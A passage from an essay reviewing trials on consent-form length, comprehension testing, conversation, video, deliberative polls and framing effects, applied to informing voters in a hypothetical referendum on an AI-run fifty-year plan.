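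Education made a much larger difference than the form did. Among people who had not finished high school, 27 percent failed to answer the question about randomisation correctly, compared with 7 percent of those with postgraduate education. People also did better at clinics that always posted the form to them before their visit, though these clinics may have been better in other ways too.

The concise form was only slightly easier to read, with a reading grade of 9.2 instead of 10.3, because sponsors and ethics committees had resisted simplification. So the trial tested a large cut in length with a small change in wording. Staff also discussed the study with participants, which may have made up for whatever either form failed to explain.

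### "No worse" and "better"

Grady and colleagues designed their study as a non-inferiority trial, which asks whether something new is at most slightly worse than the standard. The researchers have to decide in advance how much worse they would tolerate. They chose 7.5 percentage points, so the hypothesis they tried to reject was:

p(concise) − p(standard) ≤ −7.5 points

where p is the share of people who answer the randomisation question correctly. They could reject it if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the difference lay above −7.5. After allowing for differences between clinics, they estimated that the concise form was 0.75 points better, with an interval from −3.7 to +5.2. The concise form therefore passed.

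The result is compatible with the concise form being nearly 4 points worse than the standard one or about 5 points better. Because that interval includes zero, the result isn't evidence that the standard form's extra 4,100 words did harm. A hospital can still reasonably use it to justify removing them, since they did no measurable good.

How much loss of understanding is acceptable also depends on the purpose. In an electorate of 40 million, a loss of 7.5 points means three million people who would have understood the longer description but not the shorter one. The test also covers only what the researchers asked about. If a short description omits the rural railway line and no question mentions railways, the omission will not lower its readers' scores.

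An ordinary trial that finds no significant difference, especially a small one, supports an even weaker conclusion. In *Comprehension and Informed Consent*, Stunkel, Benson and colleagues (2010) gave 138 volunteers either Pfizer's standard consent form or a concise, easier one. The volunteers were joining a bioequivalence study, which checks whether two versions of a drug reach the bloodstream in the same way. The two groups had about the same average comprehension scores.

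The Hastings Center's *Clinical Trials* (2010), a press release about the study, presented this as refuting the assumption that length and complexity affect comprehension. The study was too small to support that claim. With two groups of 69, the margin of error for the difference between them is about plus or minus 17 points on a question that half the readers get right. An average over many questions is more precise, but the study could still miss a moderate difference.

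### Changing the length and keeping the wording

Few trials change a disclosure's length without also changing the difficulty of its language. Massett, Hiser and colleagues (2017), in *A Randomized Controlled Study Comparing the National Cancer Institute's Original and Revised…*, came close to doing so. They gave 153 cancer survivors one of two forms for the same colon-cancer trial. The original had 5,294 words and a reading grade of 8.5, and the concise version had 3,952 words and a reading grade of 8.4. Readers of the original got 19.94 of 24 questions right on average, and readers of the concise form got 20.73 (p = 0.188). Given how much individual scores varied, the effect of the concise form could plausibly be anywhere from a third of a question fewer right to nearly two more.

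The forms did differ in how much they reduced people's interest in joining a clinical trial. Before and after reading, participants rated how likely they were to consider joining one, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average fell from 3.88 to 3.61 with the original form, and from 3.96 to 3.15 with the concise one. The two falls differed significantly (p = 0.007).

In the approval test, two honest descriptions with similar comprehension scores could therefore produce different verdicts, and in a close referendum the choice between them could decide the result. The study doesn't show why the concise form put more people off. Perhaps the risks were easier to notice in it, in which case the 24 questions missed a real difference in what readers took in. The finding is also a single result on a hypothetical choice.

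A Japanese trial made a much larger cut in length while keeping the wording similar. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms*, Matsui, Lie and colleagues (2012) mailed people invited to join a real genetic study either a standard form of 10,459 Japanese characters or a short form of 3,602. The two forms had the same illustrations and type and nearly the same level of vocabulary, though the short form used somewhat plainer expressions and omitted some details about funding and partner studies.

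Among people who had read at least half of their form, recall did not differ consistently between the forms. Readers of the short form were better at remembering whether the study would make their names public, but worse at remembering whether they might receive their individual results. How well people thought they understood a topic did not correlate with whether they remembered it correctly.

Shortening the form did not get many more people to read it either. Among those who joined the study, 34.6 percent of people given the standard form had read none of it beforehand, compared with 30.8 percent of those given the short one. Among people who had read at least half, 38 percent found the amount of information in the short form "more than necessary", compared with 34 percent for the standard one. Five pages were apparently still too long for people who mostly trusted the researchers and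 wanted to proceed to their health check.

### Letting patients choose what to keep

If a describer has to cut a long text, it seems sensible to ask readers which parts they need. Krishnamurti and Argo (2016), in *A Patient-Centered Approach to Informed Consent*, did this with a 17-page form for a trial of an injectable asthma treatment. They showed each of 118 people with asthma a section of the form and asked which information would affect their decision. They then built a five-page form mainly from the sentences that most people considered important.

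Only 44 of the original 322 sentences passed, though the researchers restored several others to make the text coherent. The number of sentences reassuring patients about the security of their information fell from 63 to two. Patients kept much more of the information about what the trial would involve and which side effects they might get.

But they did not choose to keep the sentences about alternative treatments, although the judges in *Montgomery* held that doctors have to disclose the alternatives. The equivalent for the fifty-year plan would be a description from which voters had crossed out the plans that the AI rejected. A description may need a fact even when people are right that it would not affect their own decisions, for example because it shows a minority of readers that they have a better option.

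In a second study, 83 people with asthma received the long form, the short form or a video of the short form's content. Readers of the long form averaged 7.73 correct answers out of 13, and readers of the short form averaged 8.54. The difference was not statistically significant, but with such small groups the study could easily have missed a real difference. Readers of the short form felt more engaged.

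The university's article about this work is headlined *Shorter Patient Consent Forms, Video Formats Improve Comprehension* (Rea, 2016), but its text describes the new forms only as "equally effective" at securing understanding. This easy slip helps explain why people are more confident that shorter forms improve comprehension than the trials justify.

Yu, Fischhoff and Krishnamurti (2019), in *Implementing a New Common Rule Requirement for Informed Consent*, tested the asthma form again on 495 people. The full version had about 6,000 words and the concise one about 2,000. They also tried three variations on the concise version. One moved the most relevant sections to the front, one let readers click on the sections they wanted, and one added a box at the top with the ten statements other patients had rated most relevant.

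Readers of the full form scored 59 percent on nine true-or-false items about the most relevant facts. Readers of the concise form scored 62 percent, which was not a significant improvement. Readers of the concise form with the box scored 65 percent, which passed the strict threshold that the researchers had set to allow for several comparisons. The box added 188 words, nearly all of them repeating material further down. Making the concise form longer may therefore have helped, but the researchers compared each concise version only with the full form, not with each other.

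These scores overstate what readers knew, because a reader who guesses will get about half of true-or-false items right. If readers know a share k of the facts and guess the rest, their expected score is k + (1 − k)/2. A score of 59 percent corresponds to knowing about 17 percent of the facts, and 65 percent to knowing about 30 percent. So even with the best version, readers probably retained fewer than three of the nine facts that patients like them cared about most.

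Participants scored 62 percent with the clickable version, no better than with reading straight through. This slightly weakens the case for letting voters start from a short text and look up the rest, though the participants had no personal stake in finding anything.

### A gain in eight Thai trials

At least one trial in a real clinic has found a difference between shorter and conventional forms. In *Improved Participants' Understanding of Research Information in Real Settings*, Koonrungsesomboon, Tharavanij and colleagues tested a form designed by SIDCER, an ethics network launched by the World Health Organization. They randomly gave 258 prospective participants in eight clinical trials at a Thai hospital, or in some cases their representatives, either the trial's conventional form or a new one. The conventional forms had a median length of 2,542 words, and the new ones 1,502.

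The test was unusually demanding because readers had to apply what the form told them to practical situations, in up to 25 short scenarios, but it was lenient in letting them consult the form while they answered. With the new forms, 60.8 percent of people reached the 80 percent pass mark, compared with 41.4 percent with the conventional forms.

Part of the gain came from facts that the conventional forms had left out. When the researchers counted only the questions that both forms covered, the pass rates were 64.6 percent with the new forms and 50.8 percent with the conventional ones, so the gap shrank from 19.4 points to 13.8. Both forms contained the facts needed for these questions, so the remaining gain must come from how the new forms presented them. Their writers had selected what was relevant to the decision, used illustrations where they helped, and asked people outside medicine to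 review the text.

The improvement is hard to attribute to brevity in particular, because in two of the eight trials the new form was only about 4 and 7 percent shorter than the old one, and median reading and answering time was 30 minutes in both groups. The improvement was clearest among older people and those with less schooling, but the other subgroups were too small to show whether they benefited. *Improved participants' understanding in a healthy volunteer study* (Koonrungsesomboon, Teekachunhatean and colleagues, 2015), an earlier trial, compared the same type of form with a conventional one in 550 healthy volunteers and also found better understanding.

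The Thai results are the best evidence here that redesign can help people who face a real choice. They also show that a longer form is not necessarily more complete, since the conventional forms were longer but lacked some of the facts.

### Mortgages and privacy notices

American law requires lenders to disclose the costs of a mortgage in documents similar to consent forms. In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, Lacko and Pappalardo (2007) tested how well people understood the standard documents. The two economists at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, interviewed 36 recent borrowers and then tested more than 800.

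Felix Salmon's *How to Improve Mortgage Disclosures* (2007) reports that nearly nine in ten borrowers shown the standard documents could not identify the correct upfront charges, and that two-thirds did not realise they would pay a substantial penalty for refinancing within two years. Lacko and Pappalardo also tested a prototype that combined the disclosures into one form, organised around the main types of cost and the likely traps. The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Study on Mortgage Disclosures*, a law blog post, reports that average scores rose from 61 percent with the existing documents to 80 percent with the prototype. The gain was greatest for the more complex loans.

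Reorganising the information around what a borrower could lose produced a large improvement of nineteen points. This is encouraging for the fifty-year plan, which is very complex. A describer could group the plan's contents by what would change for the voter and what would be hard to reverse, and put the structure of the ministries in an appendix.

The evidence on privacy notices is much less encouraging. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, surveyed people about risky sexual behaviour and randomly assigned what they saw before answering. A control group saw a blank screen. The other respondents saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy, which differed in how closely they followed the usual advice on clear titles, concrete examples and readable type.

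The researchers deliberately wrote a terrible policy. In the clearest version, they told respondents that the researchers would sell respondents' data and give it to insurers. Simplifying the notice had little or no effect on how well people understood it, what rights they expected to have, or how willing they were to reveal personal information. University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* adds that respondents were pleased with the policy, and that those who saw the blank screen were satisfied too. Ben-Shahar had already argued in a book that such notices are useless, so the two researchers circulated a draft of their paper before collecting any data, to guard against suspicion that they had shaped the result.

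People's failure to read may explain the result of this survey, but it does not explain that of a second experiment the law school describes. Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz gave 1,441 users of email and social media either vague or explicit passages from the privacy policies of Google and Facebook. The wording made no measurable difference, even though there was evidence that people had read the passages closely. Many believed they had agreed to practices they found highly intrusive, even when they had read a policy that courts considered too vague to authorise those practices. Strahilevitz thinks that lay readers combine the text with their experience of what companies usually get away with.

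Voters could do the same with a description of the future. Someone who assumes governments always keep the final say over AI might read that the AI will allocate care-home places in year thirty and still think a minister can overrule it. Shorter sentences would not correct this. The describer would have to know that voters hold the assumption and contradict it explicitly.

### How long the description should be

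The evidence that longer disclosures lower comprehension is weak. The trials that changed length with little change in reading level found no reliable effect, and in the stroke trial people understood the longer of the two plain forms better. The evidence is much stronger that people could do without much of the text in existing forms, since readers repeatedly did about as well after researchers removed a quarter, two-thirds or more of the text.

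Simpler wording has a somewhat better record. The cancer forms differed by a tenth of a grade in reading level and the START forms by one grade, and neither pair produced a significant difference. The medium stroke form was almost five grades easier than the long one and did much better. *Protecting Vulnerable Research Subjects in Critical Care Trials* describes an older trial in which a sixth-grade form did better than a sixteenth-grade one, roughly the level of a university graduate. Small simplifications may be too small to matter, but the evidence comes from a few trials that differ in many other ways. The short stroke form was also even easier to read than the medium one, yet it did not do significantly better than the long one.

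None of these trials tested a form close to 18,000 words. The longest in English had 7,080, so the sixty pages are about two and a half times as long. Length could start to do harm somewhere in that range, if only because people give up, and these results don't rule that out. They also don't justify an especially short description, because a consent form concerns one treatment whose general nature most readers can imagine, whereas much of the fifty-year plan would be unfamiliar and need explaining.

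A describer choosing a length today could reasonably start with that of the medium stroke form. At 300 words a page, its 3,941 words would fill about thirteen of the sixty pages. The describer would use plain English and put the facts most likely to change votes in a box at the front. The rest could go in the searchable archive, but few voters would open it. Emanuel and colleagues note that people given a summary with a full consent form routinely ignore the full form. Whoever writes the box and the thirteen pages would therefore decide what most voters understand the plan to be.

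Readers of the medium form answered 79 percent of the questions correctly. Even if a description of the plan worked as well, many voters would still not fully understand it. Suppose a sound verdict requires three facts: that an AI allocates care-home places, that the same AI hears the appeals, and that nobody can reverse this arrangement after year thirty. If each voter has a 79 percent chance of understanding each fact, and the chances are independent, only about half will understand all three. In practice, the same people tend to do well on every question, so the share would probably be higher, but it could not exceed 79 percent.

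## Testing and improving readers' understanding

Even the best consent forms leave some readers without facts they need, so whoever runs the referendum on the fifty-year plan would want to test voters' understanding and help those who fall short. How well that works depends on which kind of understanding the test measures. For example, under the plan, the AI that allocates care-home places in year thirty also hears the appeals. A voter might recall this, pick it out from a list, work out what it means for their own mother, or explain it to a neighbour. Many people can do one of these but not another.

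### What each kind of question can miss

A recall question, such as "Who will hear appeals about care-home places?", gives readers no help with the answer. People who never took the fact in will fail it, but so will people who understood the fact, used it to decide, and then forgot it. Ulfsdotter Gunnarsson, Collier and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized study of two different consent procedures on recall*, questioned about 1,100 people two months after they had joined a Swedish trial of a phone-based tool for drinking less. Among those who had received the tool at once, only half said so. Their answers are a poor guide to what they understood when they joined.

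The same questionnaire asked people which topics they recalled reading about. This is an even weaker test of understanding, because someone can remember a paragraph on data protection without knowing what it promised.

A recognition question lets the reader choose from supplied answers. This is easier for people with poor memories or little practice at writing, but readers can guess, or agree with a statement without understanding what it implies. In a small study of diabetes in pregnancy, *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants' experiences*, all 15 participants agreed that they had known they were joining a clinical trial. Thirteen also wrongly agreed that all its treatments were standard for their condition.

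An application question requires the reader to use the fact, such as "The AI refuses your mother a place. Who can overrule it?" This is closest to what a voter has to do, but some people will answer correctly from common sense, and others who know the fact will answer wrongly because they reason badly. If readers can keep the text in front of them, the question also tests how well they search. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) describes an Italian study in which people could look up their answers in the consent form. Correct answers about the trial's benefits ranged from about 35 percent to 97 percent, depending on whether people had found the relevant passage.

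In teach-back, readers explain the matter in their own words, and a listener corrects their mistakes. Holly Taylor, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, suggests asking people how they will describe the study to their family that evening. An open answer can expose mistakes that the other methods miss. *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals* quotes a patient who said, correctly, that a computer would select the treatment group at random, but then explained that staff would enter details of the patient's condition and the computer would identify the more appropriate treatment. This patient would probably have answered a multiple-choice question about randomisation correctly.

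Teach-back favours articulate people, and a reader can pass by repeating the leaflet's sentences without understanding them. Two listeners may also score the same answer differently, which would be a serious problem with 40 million voters.

Asking people whether they feel informed is easier than testing them, but in the stroke trial and at least one other, their answers were a poor guide to what they understood. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska report that in an Argentinian study of 105 patients, 51.4 percent rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3 percent showed a high level of knowledge when tested.

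### The parts that people understand worst

Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 studies of people who had been asked to join real trials, or of their parents or guardians. Their pooled estimates differ a good deal by topic:

| What participants understood | Pooled share |
|---|---|
| They could leave at any time | 75.8% |
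| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| The potential risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| The use of a placebo (a dummy treatment) | 53.3% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% |

About 54.9 percent of trial participants could name at least one risk, twelve percentage points below the share who understood the risks by the studies' own measures. The type of question probably explains part of this gap, because naming a risk requires recall. Tam and colleagues found that studies with open-ended questions reported lower understanding of several topics, including the trial's purpose and the right to leave it.

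Results also varied widely around these averages. The 95 percent confidence interval for randomisation runs from 41.3 to 62.7 percent, and the one for placebo, based on only 15 datasets, is wider still. In the 14 studies that met Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's stricter criteria, understanding of randomisation ranged from 10 to 96 percent, so the average of 52.1 percent is not a reliable prediction for a new form.

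The order of the topics is more informative. Most people have joined and left things before, so they can guess that they may leave a trial. Randomisation contradicts what they expect from a doctor, who normally picks the treatment that seems best for them. By analogy, voters would have most trouble with the parts of the fifty-year plan that break a familiar rule. They might assume that the country could abandon the plan whenever it liked, since most policies work that way. Participants can leave a medical trial at any time, but after year thirty of the plan, the voters' assumption could be badly wrong.

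Tam and colleagues found no measurable improvement in understanding over the thirty years they covered. They suggest that trials may have become harder to explain, that researchers may not have tried hard enough, or that people may already understand as much as they are going to. They also say their analysis may have lacked the statistical power to detect an improvement.

### Conversation

In 2004, Flory and Emanuel reviewed trials of ways to improve research participants' understanding. They concluded that better forms and multimedia had limited success, and that the most effective available method was for a member of the study team or a neutral educator to spend more time talking one-on-one with participants. They also said more research was needed.

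Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, updated this work with 54 interventions from 39 articles, all tested in randomised trials. Because the trials used different tests, the researchers converted the results to a common scale, the standardised mean difference:

d = (average score with the remedy − average score without it) / standard deviation of the scores

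If d is 0.5 and the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received the remedy did better than about 69 percent of those who did not.

| Remedy | Interventions | Share with a significant gain | Pooled d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer conversation | 6 | 50% | 0.53 (0.21 to 0.84) |
| Improved form | 22 | 41% | 1.73 (0.99 to 2.47) |
| Quiz with correction | 3 | 33% | not pooled |
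| Video or computer | 16 | 31% | 0.30 (−0.23 to 0.84) |

The pooled effect of 1.73 is hard to believe as a general estimate of how much improved forms help. In 16 of the 21 comparisons with reported scores, the improved form raised scores by less than ten percentage points or lowered them. The pooled effect was also much larger in simulated studies (2.23) than in real ones (0.57), where the interval includes zero.

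There is further uncertainty about the figure for conversation because Nishimura and colleagues report it as 0.53 in their summary but 1.03 in their results section. Both figures favour conversation, but the pooled estimate comes from only four trials. The individual trials are easier to interpret. In one with 230 cancer patients, an extra phone call from an oncology nurse raised average scores from 66 to 83 percent. In another, 113 patients with HIV had an additional conversation with the doctor enrolling them, and their scores hardly changed (60 against 63 percent). The nurse's call is good evidence that conversation can improve understanding, but adding a conversation doesn't guarantee improvement.

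A third trial, with 57 cancer patients, compared doctors' usual approach with a procedure that ensured full disclosure. Understanding scores rose from 62 to 74 percent, but this was the only trial in the review in which trying to improve understanding reduced enrolment. Because better understanding can reduce approvals, people seeking approval have a reason not to improve it.

The largest experiment with conversation took place outside medicine. Avdeenko varied how interviewers asked 7,752 people in rural Pakistan for consent to a survey. An animated video made understanding worse, while discussing the consent text with people significantly improved it. Neither meaningfully changed how many people agreed to take part.

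The reason conversation helps is less clear. It lets people ask questions and lets the other person notice their mistakes. It also takes longer and repeats the main facts, so a trial that compares a form alone with the form plus a phone call can't separate these effects.

A thirty-minute conversation with each of 40 million voters would take 20 million hours, or a year's work for about 12,500 people. A machine could hold some of these conversations. One small trial in Nishimura and colleagues' review used a computer character to explain a consent form. People with adequate health literacy understood more when either the character or a person explained the form than when they read it alone, and the two explainers did not differ significantly. But that comparison included only 18 people, so the trial could have missed a large difference.

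Group discussion would also save time. In Vellore, India, 118 parents of malnourished children either discussed a study in a group with a nurse or received individual counselling. Both sets of parents averaged 73 percent on understanding. The trial counted as a failure for group discussion because it produced no improvement, but a referendum would benefit if a quicker method worked as well.

### Quizzes and fact sheets

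A quiz with correction tells readers what they got wrong and lets them try again. In one trial of 100 older volunteers, one group took a single quiz and the other repeated the quiz up to three times if they made any mistakes. The first group averaged 69 percent and the second averaged 89 percent. Repeating a quiz costs very little, but people who see the same questions three times may just memorize the answers. A better check would use one set of questions to teach and then a new scenario to test.

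In two smaller comparisons involving 56 people with mental illness, staff asked questions while going through the form and supplied the correct answers. Scores rose from 57 percent to 67 or 68 percent, but with so few people neither result was statistically significant.

Fact sheets have a weaker record. *Video results in slightly better informed consent more satisfaction*, an article for research professionals, reports on a trial that Taylor and colleagues published in 2021, with 273 people who were joining six real studies. Those who received a fact sheet neither understood more nor felt more satisfied than those who went through the standard process. Those who watched a video of the study's lead researcher talking to an actor playing a participant scored slightly higher.

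Readers should not have to go looking for the important parts. In the Swedish trial, one group saw all the consent information on one page, while the other had to click links to read how the researchers would handle their data. Two months later, the second group remembered less about it. This is another reason to put the care-home appeals on the first page and not in the searchable archive.

### Video

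Videos are attractive because a describer can make one and show it to everybody. After the 2004 review, Emanuel was sceptical in the news article *Study needed on consent process*, saying that if researchers wanted to make a consent video, ethics committees should ask them to evaluate how well it worked.

Gouda, Glover and colleagues (2026), in *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, tested video-assisted consent in a real study of obesity and heart disease at Duke University. They randomly assigned 1,535 people to an 11-page online text, either alone or with a video of about 13.5 minutes. The video had three versions with the same script, presented by a doctor, by an actor playing a patient, or as an animation. People who then agreed to join answered seven questions, and five correct answers counted as adequate comprehension.

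With text alone, 87.3 percent reached this mark, compared with 85.9 percent with the doctor, 87.2 percent with the patient and 83.9 percent with the animation. None of these differed significantly from the text. Between 53.0 percent (with the patient video) and 62.4 percent (with the doctor) agreed to join, and these differences could also be due to chance (p = 0.07).

This is much better evidence than the earlier small trials, and it means that adding a video is unlikely to help much for people like these, who all had internet access, a smartphone and good enough English to read the text. The test was also fairly easy, with questions about topics people tend to understand best, such as voluntariness and the right to withdraw. A video might still have helped with a harder topic.

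Video may also help people who struggle with written text. *Electronic informed consent*, a review of trials, describes one in which people who received the information by video scored 64 percent two weeks later, compared with 40 percent for those who received a written version in a local language or heard trained staff present it. Avdeenko's animation had the opposite effect, so the quality of a particular video and how well it suits the audience probably matter more than the medium.

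Gouda and colleagues tested understanding only among the people who consented, so it is unknown whether the 647 who did not consent understood the study better or worse. This omission would be serious in the approval test. If voters rejected the fifty-year plan because they wrongly believed it abolished pensions, their refusal would be as badly informed as an approval based on a mistake.

### Deliberative polls

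Consent trials concern people's decisions about their own bodies. A deliberative poll is more like the referendum because it asks a sample of the public to judge policies that would affect everyone. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, proposed the method in 1988.

The organisers survey a random sample of the population, then invite the respondents to spend a weekend together, usually paying them and covering their travel. They send them briefing material that advisers with opposing views have checked for balance. Participants discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators, and each group agrees on questions for a panel of competing experts. At the end, participants answer the original survey again. In the better designs, a control group answers both surveys without attending, which shows how much opinion would have changed anyway.

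*Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) describes the first national poll of this kind, held over a weekend in Manchester in 1994, when about 300 people from across Britain discussed crime. Before the weekend, about half the participants knew that Britain had a larger prison population than other countries in Western Europe, and afterwards about 80 percent did. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to reduce crime fell from 57 to 38 percent.

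A more recent example, *America in One Room*, brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas in 2019 to discuss five issues, including immigration and the economy. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 percent. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62 to 21 percent. A control group's answers to the same questions changed much less.

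These are large changes for one weekend. If a similar event lowered approval of the fifty-year plan by a third as much as Republicans' views on immigration shifted, approval would drop from 62 to 49 percent and the plan would lose. Approval could also rise, since deliberative polls move opinion in different directions on different questions. That variation is part of the evidence that the method doesn't simply push people towards one party.

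It is harder to say how much of the change comes from understanding. Participants learn facts, but they also meet people they disagree with, hear experts argue, and may spend more time on politics than they have in years. A bond for every newborn may have lost support because people learned what it would cost or because somebody at their table argued well against it. The second reason isn't necessarily a bad one, but a test of factual knowledge wouldn't detect it.

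A deliberative poll could replace the referendum, in which case a few hundred people would decide for 40 million. Or it could run before the referendum and show everyone else what the participants thought after a weekend of study. The second use leaves the decision with the voters, but most of them will still not have done that study themselves.

### Estimating the vote of a better-informed public

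A cheaper method is to estimate what people would think if they knew more, without teaching them anything. Political scientists call the results "enlightened preferences". Researchers use an ordinary survey that records people's opinions, their characteristics and how much they know, and compare well-informed and poorly informed people who are otherwise similar.

Suppose 40 percent of voters live in villages and 60 percent in cities, and that half of each group knows the main facts about the plan:

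| | Approve, know little | Approve, know the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Village voters | 70% | 30% |
| City voters | 80% | 60% |

Overall approval is 62 percent. To estimate what it would be if everybody knew the facts, the analyst assigns all village voters the 30 percent approval rate and all city voters the 60 percent rate. The estimate is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 60 = 48 percent, so the better-informed public would reject the plan.

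Larry Bartels used a regression to do this with many characteristics at once in *Uninformed Votes* (1996). In simplified form, the probability that a person votes for a candidate is:

P(vote) = Φ(K × Xβ₁ + (1 − K) × Xβ₀)

X stands for the person's characteristics, such as age, income, religion and region. K is how well informed they are, from 0 to 1. β₁ measures how those characteristics relate to the vote among fully informed people, and β₀ does the same for completely uninformed people. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. After estimating β₁ and β₀, Bartels set K to 1 for everyone, left X unchanged, and averaged the predicted votes.

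He applied this to the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, measuring K by interviewers' ratings of how well informed each person seemed. On average, an individual's probability of voting for a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the "fully informed" estimate. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than the model predicted for fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better.

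Scott Althaus extended the approach to opinions on policy, most fully in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), and relied more on factual questions to measure knowledge. His simulated informed public was more progressive than the real one on many social issues but more conservative about the size of government, so the correction doesn't consistently favour one side.

This method assumes that uninformed villagers would think like informed ones if they learned the same facts. That may be false if, for example, the villagers who studied the plan did so because they use the railway and had heard that it would close. Their 30 percent approval would then partly reflect their dependence on trains, and villagers who never take one might read every page and still vote yes. An analyst can control for train use in the regression, but not for every reason someone might have for becoming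 informed.

The method also can't show how people would react to facts that nobody in the survey knows. "Fully informed" only means at the top of the scale, and Bartels's scale was an interviewer's impression of how informed each respondent was. If no voter has discovered that the same AI hears the care-home appeals, setting K to 1 won't show how voters would react to that fact. Deliberative polls are better in this respect because organisers can give participants facts that are new to all of them.

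### Who counts as having understood

Whoever runs the referendum still has to decide what score is good enough. A pass mark like the five out of seven that Gouda and colleagues used lets someone pass without knowing the one fact that would have changed their mind. It would be safer to list a few facts that every voter must know, such as which decisions nobody can reverse, and to test those with scenarios. The list gives its author a lot of power, for the same reasons the description does, so opponents of the plan should help write it.

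Leaving out the votes of people who fail a comprehension test would exclude some groups more than others. Less-educated participants in the START trial were less likely to understand randomisation. Tam and colleagues found the same pattern in the studies they reviewed, where less-educated participants were also less likely to understand placebo and the right to leave. Among the people Gouda and colleagues tested, about 81 percent of Black participants and 89 percent of White participants reached the pass mark. Counting only those who passed would have cut the Black share of the group from 22.3 to 20.8 percent.

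This shift is small, but it would matter in a close vote, and a harder test could produce a larger shift. The group giving approval would also be more educated than the public that has to live under the plan. Southern US states set an ugly precedent by using literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until Congress suspended the tests there in 1965.

Teaching people and testing them again avoids some of this, though a few will never pass and others will refuse to take a test. The test is probably more useful for judging the description before the vote. The organisers could give both to a random sample of a few thousand people, including many with little schooling, and rewrite whatever they misunderstood. If most of them still wrongly thought after the rewrite that a minister could overrule the AI, the organisers should postpone the referendum.

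On the day, everyone would vote, and a random sample would also answer questions about the plan. Suppose the results matched the invented survey above, with 76 percent approval among people who knew little and 48 percent among those who knew the facts. The 62 percent total would then be a poor reason for the AI to go ahead, even though the organisers had counted every vote correctly.

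## How added information can distort a decision

Voters who could answer every question about the fifty-year plan might still approve it under one description and reject it under another, because the wording may affect how much each fact matters to them. A comprehension test would miss this effect because it detects only misunderstandings, such as when a voter misreads a figure and so judges a different plan from the one proposed.

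To tell the two apart, the organisers could write two accurate descriptions of the same future, give each to a random half of a sample, and ask both halves the same factual questions. If the scores differ, at least one description is confusing people. If the scores match but the verdicts don't, the wording is probably swaying readers, though the questions may also have missed a difference in understanding. The two forms for the colon-cancer trial came close to this second result, since readers scored about equally well but lost different amounts of interest in joining a trial.

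### Surgery or radiation

Psychologists call it a framing effect when people choose differently because someone has worded the same facts differently. Barbara McNeil and three colleagues reported a famous example in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982). They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some people read how many of 100 patients would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would have died:

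| Of 100 patients | Surgery: alive / dead | Radiation: alive / dead |
|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 / 10 | 100 / 0 |
| After one year | 68 / 32 | 77 / 23 |
| After five years | 34 / 66 | 22 / 78 |

*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports that 18 percent of those who read the survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44 percent of those who read the deaths. At least 26 percent of such people would therefore have chosen differently if they had read the other version. Experienced doctors were as susceptible as patients.

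Tversky and Kahneman call the principle that these choices violate invariance. If D₁ and D₂ describe the same options, the verdict should be the same:

V(U(D₁)) = V(U(D₂))

People may have understood the numbers but reacted differently to each wording, because cutting the risk of immediate death from 10 percent to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90 to 100 percent.

Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, offer a simpler explanation. They repeated the experiment with 150 Italian students and found an even larger effect, with 81.3 percent choosing surgery in the survival version and 20.0 percent in the mortality version. But some students complained about the arithmetic because they had added the 10, 32 and 66 deaths from surgery and got 108 deaths among 100 patients. The figures are running totals, so the total is 66 deaths.

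In a second experiment, the researchers changed the mortality version to say that 10 patients would die during surgery, 22 more within a year, and 34 more within five years. With this wording, 71.1 percent of readers chose surgery, compared with 73.3 percent of those who read a similarly clarified survival version. In a third experiment, all 430 participants read a mortality version, and 17.0 percent of those given the original wording chose surgery, compared with 68.5 percent of those given the clearer one. Of those who chose radiation after reading the original wording, 45 percent said they did so for its long-term benefit, though more patients survive five years after surgery than after radiation.

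Much of this famous effect therefore seems to come from misunderstanding. But the second experiment had only 45 people in each group, so it could have missed a real difference of up to about 20 points. Two earlier studies that gave the deaths separately for each period also had conflicting results on whether framing still mattered.

A description of the fifty-year plan could easily cause the same confusion. If it says that 40 rural stations will have closed by year ten and 90 by year thirty, some voters will count 130 closures. The organisers can find this mistake by asking one question and correct it by writing "50 more by year thirty". The effect of wording on voters' views of the power grid would be harder to deal with. Voters are unlikely to misread either "a 2 percent chance that the grid fails for a month" or "a 98 percent chance that it never does", but the first may well worry them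 more.

McNeil and her colleagues also found that surgery became more attractive when they named the treatments. It isn't obvious whether naming the treatments or leaving them unnamed distorts the choice, because a name calls up both prejudices and things people know. Telling voters that "an AI" rather than "a central office" will allocate care-home places would also call up both.

### Too many facts at once

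People may also choose worse when they have more to compare. Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2006) ran three experiments in which 303 working-age adults chose between hospitals and answered questions about them. The published version, *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (2007), reports that simpler presentations worked better, particularly for people who were less comfortable with numbers. These people understood more and made better choices when the format required less mental work and made the meaning of important figures clear. For example, a table can list nurses per hundred patients, where a higher number is better, instead of patients per nurse, where a lower number is better.

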